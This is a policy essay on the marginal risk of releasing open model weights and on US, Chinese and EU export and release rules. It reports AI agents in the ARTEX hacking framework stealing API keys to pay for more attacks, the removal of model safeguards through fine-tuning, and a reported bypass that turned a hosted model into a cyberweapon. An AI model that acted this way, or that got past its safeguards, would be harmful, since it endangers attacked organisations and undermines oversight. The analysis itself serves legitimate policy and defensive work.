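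### Choosing the comparison

The measured effect of publishing a model's weights depends heavily on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose attackers manage 100 serious intrusions a year with ordinary tools, and 160 with the hosted and older open models they already have. If a developer then publishes a stronger model and the number rises to 200, the increase is 40 over existing models but 100 over ordinary tools.

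| Baseline | Intrusions without the release | Intrusions the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 100 | 100 |
| Existing hosted and open models as well | 160 | 40 |
| The same, but a rival publishes an equally strong model a month later | About 197 | About 3 |

If two developers both use the last baseline, both will publish and neither will take responsibility for the 40 extra intrusions. The baseline is tempting to each developer because a rival is nearly always close behind. A regulator deciding for both at once should use the middle row.

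A baseline that moves with each release causes a similar problem. Suppose a rule allows any model that adds less than 10 per cent to the harm already possible. Ten successive releases could each add 5 per cent and pass, yet together raise the total by 63 per cent. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each release with the harm possible on a fixed date.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to measure both the benefits and the risks against what existing open models already provide. If older open models already give attackers most of what they need, they probably do the same for hospitals and start-ups. A developer that measures the risks against existing models, but the benefits against having no AI, will nearly always conclude that it should publish.

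### Evidence from hacking

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda, whose campaign reached at least 14 countries, used DeepSeek and another commercial language model. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that ARTEX probably lets a single operator try more techniques on more targets than they could manually.

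This is good evidence that AI helped the attackers, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing the weights. It is still unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights, and nobody knows how far it would have got with a different model, or with none. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. A Google researcher quoted by iTnews was more cautious, calling the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers and saying there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge.

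According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX can connect to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to Chinese models. In the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 gave NDTV much the same explanation, adding that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much more work to get past.

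So attackers who had a choice mostly picked a model with weak safeguards. A hosted service that was as cheap and had equally weak safeguards might have suited them as well, and DeepSeek runs one. The FBI's evidence therefore supports requiring better safeguards more than it supports restricting publication, although publication makes safeguards much harder to maintain.

Figures for the growth of AI-assisted hacking have a similar weakness. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. Neither company could observe what the same groups would have done without AI. Some of the 126 attacks CrowdStrike counted may also have replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand.

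Closed models, the baseline for judging the harm open models add, can also help attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes one person who used both Chinese and Western models to break into systems in Asia. OpenAI found attackers using its hosted models for technical work that included setting up DeepSeek on their own machines. Because the closed model helped these attackers use the open one, it would be hard to say which added the harm.

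A provider can close an attacker's account, but the attacker may have others. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that ARTEX agents stole the digital keys companies use to pay for AI models. The agents tested and pooled the keys, then used them to pay for the search for more. The campaign began on 3 October and Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, after the agents sent records of their work to decoy systems Amazon had set up.

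How much publication adds to the harm from hacking then depends on how fast providers react. Vapor Panda attacked about 18 organisations a day. If it had relied on a hosted model and lost access for good after three days, it would have reached about 55 organisations instead of 200. If the provider had taken 33 days to notice, as long as Amazon's case lasted, the group would have finished three weeks before then. With downloaded weights, no provider can cut the attacker off. Publication probably adds to the harm, but nobody has measured how much, and the amount will change as providers get better or worse at policing their customers.

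### Evidence from biology

Biology has a better experiment, though it makes a different comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. Both attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

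The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2 per cent) did so in the group with language models and five (6.6 per cent) in the group without, a difference well within chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

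The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect even a large effect on the main measure. By a rough calculation, AI could have lowered the success rate by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six, which would nearly double it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into capable virologists. It does not rule out a smaller effect, which could matter a great deal if millions of people had the model.

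No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, predicted in November 2026 that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do real harm.

The trial compared language models with the internet, not open models with closed ones, so even a clear result would not have settled the argument about publication. To measure marginal risk, researchers would need to give one group a hosted model with its normal safeguards and another group an open model with its safeguards removed. Such a trial would have to be far larger, because reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent would require about 350 people in each group.

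### Safeguards that last

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and sometimes do so by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes. Most methods train a finished model to refuse certain requests or forget certain facts. The knowledge often remains in the model, and a little further training makes it accessible again.

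*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for biological weapons, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps.

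The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The experiment also used small models, and a well-funded state could do much more retraining than the researchers attempted. Filtering hinders misuse most among people with little money and few documents of their own, who are also the most likely to need a model's help.

Hacking skills are harder to filter out than knowledge of dangerous viruses, which is a small and fairly distinct part of what people write, because they overlap heavily with the skills for programming and repairing computers. Chinese developers have tried anyway. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its newest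 flagship Qwen model. These steps followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of such technology.

Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing hacking material from training a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. The developers have an interest in describing their models as safe, so outside testers would need to check how much hacking ability remains and how much returns after further training.

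### Forms a release rule can take

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. Bateman and colleagues, by contrast, think a wide range of release strategies is acceptable for most models, and would add "precautionary friction" only for a few with especially dangerous abilities. The two positions agree about harmless models and clearly dangerous ones, but differ over models whose risks nobody has measured. The evidence from hacking and biology suggests that this group includes most of the strongest models now.

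Under either approach, a regulator has several kinds of rule to choose from, and can combine them.

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before publication | Show that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities | Later tools or training may bring out an ability that the tests missed |
| Staged access | Give the model to a few users, then to more, before publishing the weights | Nobody can reverse the last stage |
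| Fixed delay | Wait for a set period after an ability first appears anywhere | It barely affects developers who are already that far behind |
| Threshold | Meet extra duties above a set level of compute or ability | Efficient models can fall below a compute threshold |

A test is useful only if it covers the model that attackers will have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attempted such a test before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "high" risk level. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological ability. OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because of these results.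 The company tested for the right risk, but it also chose the baseline and evaluated the results itself.

Staged access gives defenders time, which is why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Open developers can do something similar, as Z.ai did when it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The warnings protected organisations that acted on them, but the model could still be used to attack anyone else, as the Firefox tests described earlier showed.

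A fixed delay on publishing weights is simple to specify, but AISI estimates that open models are already four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking. A six-month rule would therefore change little for most developers who now publish weights. It would mainly stop leading companies from publishing the weights of their newest models, which hardly any of them currently want to do.

The effect of any of these rules also depends on which developers it covers. Suppose three developers reach the same dangerous ability in January, May and November, and each would publish its weights immediately if no rule prevented it. A rule that binds only the first developer delays publication by four months. Binding the first two delays it by ten months, and binding all three delays it until a fourth developer reaches the ability and publishes. Özcan and colleagues found no such common standard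 in 2025, so one company could publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

### The European Union's rules on open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Even if the developer publishes the weights, it must then evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

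Many capable open models fall below that threshold, including DeepSeek-V3 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. A designation made after the weights are published changes the developer's obligations to the regulator but doesn't affect copies already downloaded, so the Commission would need to act quickly.

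A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will build on the model, because an open model is hard to monitor once it is released. The code also exempts a closed model from its security measures if some open model is more capable. This exemption is a sensible use of marginal risk, but like the rising threshold in the American Diffusion Rule, it lets the most permissive publisher set the level for everyone else.

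The Act does not ban publishing risky models outright, but the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of their use yet. They matter most to companies with European customers. A laboratory that gives its models away and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose, although European businesses might stop using its models if the Commission acted against it.

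### Copies, exports and free speech

A developer who withdraws a model's weights cannot recall the copies already made, because weights spread in the same way as program code. The program ARTEX was still widely installed in early November, about a month after its author withdrew the code. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher. By then there was also a commercial version.

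Licence conditions don't reliably prevent misuse either. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues mention that the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Meta could sue a company that broke the terms, but it has no practical way to sue a foreign army or a criminal it cannot identify.

American export law also has a gap for published weights. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, generally do not apply to unclassified software and technology that somebody has already published, and posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. The government can therefore require a licence to send private weights to a customer in another country, but the developer can usually avoid that requirement by publishing them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.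 For a finished model, the controls have to apply before the weights are uploaded.

The Commerce Department could try to close the gap, since it wrote the exclusion into its own regulations. It has already kept some controls on encryption software even after publication. Those controls led to lawsuits that would also affect any legal dispute over weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that a government may regulate what a program does if its aim is not to suppress the ideas in it.

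Weights don't fit these cases neatly. Nobody writes them by hand, and a person learns almost nothing by reading billions of numbers, so weights seem more like a machine than an essay. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and they discuss what they find. American courts have not settled which comparison is better.

The form of the rule would affect its chances in court. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which an official must give permission before anybody may publish. In 1979 a judge blocked *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A duty to test a model and report the results would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to get a licence before publishing, though it would stop fewer releases.

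Even a rule that targets what a model can do, rather than the ideas it expresses, would have to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The government would need evidence that the weights add real danger beyond what people can already obtain. For hacking that evidence is indirect, and for biology the main trial found no clear effect. A treaty would not remove this requirement, because American courts hold treaties to the Constitution too. A release standard that depends on American participation therefore needs better measurements of this added danger before a dangerous model is public.

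## Whether separate national controls add up

A shared release standard would be unnecessary if the United States and China each kept dangerous models out of circulation through its own laws. Both governments moved in that direction in 2026. In June the United States sent an order to one company, and in October China published draft export rules for its whole AI industry. Each acted without waiting for the other to agree, which was far faster than negotiating a treaty. But an attacker can get a model by several routes, and separate controls can replace an agreement only if they close the same routes.

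### The American order of June 2026

At the start of June, an executive order set up a voluntary system for AI companies to work with the government on releasing leading models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide within hours. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never applied export controls to AI models this way. It used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

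The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking access from certain countries would not have been enough to comply, since a user's location doesn't establish their citizenship.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make it work as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities.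 If Anthropic was right about those models, the order removed one source of a capability that attackers could still get elsewhere.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. These organisations had been without it for two weeks. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

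The order had no effect on Chinese developers. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the same month, and anyone cut off from Anthropic's models could download it. GLM-5.2 was a weaker substitute, but an attacker who switched to it no longer depended on a provider that could close their account.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The legal argument depends on what a user receives. American export law lets the Commerce Department control "technology", and it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

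Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call remote access to the model a release of it. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

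Commerce could answer that hosted access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities through distillation. That risk is real, but export law treats a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not an export of this kind, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Another argument, which Rozenshtein considers plausible, is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build cyberattack tools. But the June letter restricted the two models as a whole and named no particular kind of answer.

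The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. That rule is much more relevant to concerns about Chinese state hackers than to a ban that covers a Canadian office worker. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. Lifting the restrictions did not by itself settle that question, so a future order could face the same challenge.

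American export law applies least clearly to hosted access, where a developer can enforce restrictions most easily. It applies much more clearly to private weights, because sending the file abroad transfers the technology. But it generally doesn't apply to weights a developer has already published.

### China's draft rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI, to the country's export control list. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies whose export China would prohibit and 17 that would need a licence.

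The prohibitions mostly concern sensitive data and uses. They cover models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and capable AI agents for use in defence, central government systems or critical infrastructure. They also cover AI that writes malicious code able to attack such systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, perhaps because defenders use it too.

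The licence rule for large models matters most for publication. It would cover a model's weights, source code and design, and the methods for training it efficiently. A model needs to meet only one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None, on available estimates | Developers with few chips build efficient models that stay below it |
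| At least two trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A developer can design a model just under the limit |
| "Global leading" ability | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body |

According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs were at about a fifth of the first limit. If Chinese developers increased their training compute fourfold each year, they would reach the limit in about 14 months. A chip shortage could make this take much longer.

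Some models now meet the size test, but it is badly suited to harm that needs only local action. The largest model that fits on a gaming card is about a fiftieth of the size limit, so the test applies to the models that individuals would find hardest to run. None of DeepSeek's models met the test, although DeepSeek was Vapor Panda's main supplier.

The third test could fill some of that gap. It covers models that rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance, specialised abilities, number of user requests and training efficiency. A small model could meet it by being unusually efficient, and DeepSeek might meet it through heavy use. But rankings often disagree, and a model could drop out of the top ten because its rivals improved, even though it was as dangerous as before.

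### Exemptions and the duty to register

China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, including open-source releases and published research, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Requiring a licence for Kimi K3's weights would have been pointless, since people all over the world already had copies. The exemption also gave developers a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rules became final.

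The government also planned to make new open-source exports easier by using automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If automatic licences work as the name suggests, developers would have to apply but could expect approval. The ministry would learn about a release in advance, which could be useful, but it would need some power to refuse a licence if it found a serious danger. The final rules would have to settle whether it had that power.

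The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December, so the new licence requirements and the promised exemptions appear not to have taken effect by then.

A duty to register exports of the listed technologies started immediately, on 16 October, and covers exports already under way. Companies must register before selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or transferring it to foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example. It is less clear whether a company must register before posting weights on a public website. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

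Registration gives the government information but is not permission. Officials could use it to see which technologies companies are sending abroad and then decide which should need a licence. Chinese authorities also know more about some transfers through registration than any foreign inspector would. An international body could benefit from these records, but China has not promised to share them.

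### What changed at Chinese developers

Ding and Anderson say the more cautious releases by Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba followed a series of government signals. One was the draft, and another came in early November, when China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

The timing makes it doubtful that the draft led to all of this. Z.ai had finished its security review of GLM-5.3 by August, two months before the draft. Tencent released Hy4 within about a month of the draft. If Tencent removed hacking material from the original training data, it must have started well before October, but it could have taught a finished model to refuse dangerous requests much more quickly.

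The companies' actions don't quite match the draft's incentives either. Reducing a model's hacking ability would not exempt it from the licence rule, which is based on compute, size and ranking, though it might help the model avoid the ban on technology for writing malicious code. Alibaba may have withheld its weights to avoid trouble with regulators, and it may also have wanted to charge for access, as the leading American companies do. Developers had other reasons for caution, including the publicity about Chinese models in cyberattacks.

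Whatever the reasons for it, Alibaba's decision shows that the number of dangerous models made public can fall without an international agreement. But Alibaba could reverse the decision with its next model, and no foreign government would have grounds to object. A competitor could also publish a similar model and win over Alibaba's former users.

### Comparing the two systems

The American and Chinese systems look most alike in their use of a threshold of 10^26 operations. The figure appeared in a 2023 American executive order and then in the AI Diffusion Rule, and California has also adopted it. China's commerce ministry said it had looked to international practice in writing its draft. Governments can therefore copy each other's rules without negotiating. But the threshold currently has little effect in either export system, because the United States has withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, the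 June letter contained no compute threshold, and no known Chinese model reaches China's.

Their purposes overlap only partly. American officials worried about what foreigners might do with two models that were good at hacking. The Chinese ministry also mentioned attacks by criminals and other non-state groups, but its draft is at least as much about keeping valuable technology in China. The same announcement covers solar panels and medicines. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets. A government that thinks this way might keep a dangerous model from foreigners and still give it to its own intelligence service.

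The difference in purpose helps explain why the two governments treat hosted access in opposite ways. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), China's controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because a customer can use the model that way without obtaining the underlying technology. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that owned the servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

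| How someone gets the model | American export controls | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign user of a hosted service | Two models needed a licence from June 2026, later lifted | Outside the rules |
| Private transfer of weights abroad | Commerce can require a licence | Licence if the model meets a test |
| New weights published for anyone | Generally outside the rules once public | Licence if the model meets a test, probably automatic |
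| Copy of weights already public | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| User in the developer's own country | Outside the rules, unless a foreign person | Outside the rules |

China's approach to hosted access makes more sense for harms that need only local action, because the provider can still watch users and cut them off. But neither country firmly limits the publication of models, which matters most. Even if both governments enforced every rule perfectly, a developer could probably still publish a capable new model, and criminals in any country could run it.

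Another problem with relying on export controls, shown in the last row of the table, is that they apply when technology crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, whereas a local attacker may never need to import anything. The draft would not have stopped Vapor Panda, even if DeepSeek had met every test. Only a rule on what developers may release or what attackers may do within China could have applied, and the Chinese government would have had to enforce it against a group it supported.

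Now that the June restrictions are gone, the American system doesn't single out any model by name, although Commerce could send another letter at any time. The Chinese draft would cover future transfers of four very large models because of their size, and an uncertain number of others because of their ranking. It would not cover weights that are already public. Developers in a third country would face neither system unless they depended on American or Chinese technology.

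### When separate restraint can hold

Two governments can sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty, depending on how much harm each expects to suffer. Suppose publishing a dangerous model does 8 units of harm to each country, whichever one publishes it, and a second publication adds no harm. A country gains 3 units in customers and influence if it publishes alone, and 1 unit if both publish.

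If China withholds its model, the United States gets 0 by withholding too and 3 − 8 = −5 by publishing, so it should withhold. If China publishes, the damage will happen anyway. The United States then gets −8 by withholding and 1 − 8 = −7 by publishing, so it should publish too. China faces the same choice, so the outcome is stable if both withhold or if both publish. For both to withhold, each government needs good evidence that the other will do so, but neither needs to threaten punishment.

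If the damage to each country is only 2 units, publishing alone gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 from joint restraint. If the other country publishes, publishing too gives −1 and withholding gives −2. Each government therefore does better by publishing, whatever the other does, even though both prefer joint restraint to joint publication. The two would need an agreement with penalties or payments, because good information will not solve this problem.

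These two cases roughly match the earlier contrast between biological weapons, which threaten both countries, and hacking, where a government may think most victims will be abroad. Separate national controls are therefore more likely to add up for biological risks, provided each government can see what the other is testing and withholding. Neither the June letter nor the Chinese draft gives the other government that information.

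### Voluntary promises and American testing

The companies' own promises could be a second source of restraint. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might notice that a company had broken its own rules before releasing a model. But these provisions don't limit how much compute a company may use or which weights it may publish, and no Chinese developer signed.

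Federal policy on foreign open models has mostly been to test them after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Defenders can use the results to learn what to expect, but by then attackers have the weights too. The White House's August plan for voluntary reviews would not have changed this, because it exempted open models. Officials have also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would help a hospital's customers judge its suppliers but give the government no information about criminals.

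Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a different defence in November, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A better model can help defenders find flaws first, but they still have to install the repairs. A lead over China also does not take an older model away from anyone who has downloaded it.

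### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk directly about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House announced the dialogue after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, describes a first round that month, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and gives 27 November as the next date. It is unclear what, if anything, came of the November round.

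Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Even a written agreement would have little bearing on compute or model release, since a human can approve every step of a cyberattack that uses an open model.

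The talks came closer to release rules when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this from a speech he prepared for 10 November. Such an exchange could help with the first case above, in which each government mainly needs evidence of the other's restraint. But a developer could share excellent testing methods and still release a model that failed the tests, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when a model fails.

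Compute remains a source of conflict. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule, which the United States made alone, may slow Chinese training, but it also helps explain why Beijing might suspect that an American safety proposal was another attempt to hold its companies back.

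Experts expect the US-China talks on AI safety to produce little more than a way to exchange warnings. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. A serious attack could change what the two governments will accept, but these statements make it unwise to plan on a binding agreement soon.

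Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even an incident channel would first require each government to set up a system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents justify a warning. The channel could be valuable if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital, because Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. It would be much less useful against a campaign like Vapor Panda's, where the government receiving the complaint may already know who the attackers are.

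## What earlier regimes show about who must join

Governments have already written rules for other technologies that let one actor harm people in many countries, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, more hesitantly, solar geoengineering. Some of these rules cover nearly every state and others only a few dozen suppliers, so their records offer evidence about who has to join.

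### A nuclear treaty and a suppliers' group

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Under its central exchange, five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons but may not help anyone else get them. The other 186 forgo nuclear weapons because they expect their neighbours to do the same, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear facilities (Horovitz and Schneider, *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, 2026).

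Horovitz and Schneider count more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today, besides Israel and the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb in violation of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation*.

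Inspectors can check a declared reactor fairly well, but a state that wants to cheat will probably do so elsewhere. After Iraq cheated this way in the 1980s, the IAEA drew up an "additional protocol" that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. By the IAEA's count in June 2025, 191 states had basic inspection agreements in force and 144 also had the protocol. Uranium is very hard to handle without leaving traces, and when inspectors used these wider powers in Iran in 2019 and 2020, they found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations.

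Finding Iran's breach did not settle how to respond to it. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency, and the United States and Israel later attacked the country. Their targets included declared facilities where inspectors had found no sign that Iran was diverting material. A dispute over how to describe Iran's programme then prevented agreement at the treaty's 2026 review conference, the third in a row to fail. Horovitz and Schneider still consider the treaty resilient because nearly every government wants few nuclear-armed states.

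A smaller group of countries controls nuclear supplies. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporters began meeting the next year as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes the group's guidelines as a common standard for countries competing to sell nuclear goods. They cover nuclear material and equipment and, since 1992, "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The group added these after members discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

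The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not binding, and powerful members have bent them. The guidelines required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, but Russia exported nuclear equipment to India and China exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had accepted such inspections (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The group later exempted India under American pressure, despite some members' reluctance. A supplier group for chips could expect similar requests for exceptions.

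### The Khan network

The best-documented breach, Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear trade network, got past both arrangements. Khan ran Pakistan's programme to build centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for a bomb. He used information stolen or otherwise acquired in Europe in the 1970s and built a network of foreign companies to buy the parts. The network gradually turned from importing to exporting, with Iran, Libya and North Korea as its main customers (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*).

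Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from the network, each with roughly 100 different components, so the network had to supply about a million parts. The finished plant could have made enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The network made the parts outside Pakistan and sent much of the equipment through Dubai. Libya also ordered a workshop to make its own parts, and most of the machine tools for it came from Europe. Many of these tools were good enough to make the parts but may not have been on the suppliers' dual-use list.

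American and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had signs that he was helping Iran and North Korea. They did not stop him until October 2003, when they diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, then gave him a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest. By 2006 it had not prosecuted any of the other Pakistanis it had detained.

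Universal membership of the NPT would have helped against Khan's network, because Pakistan was outside the treaty. But two of Khan's three main customers, including Libya, were members throughout, as were several of the countries his network used as workshops or ports. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to enforce export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction, in effect extending to all states a task that began in a limited group of states. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences counts the resolution among the positive developments in non-proliferation.

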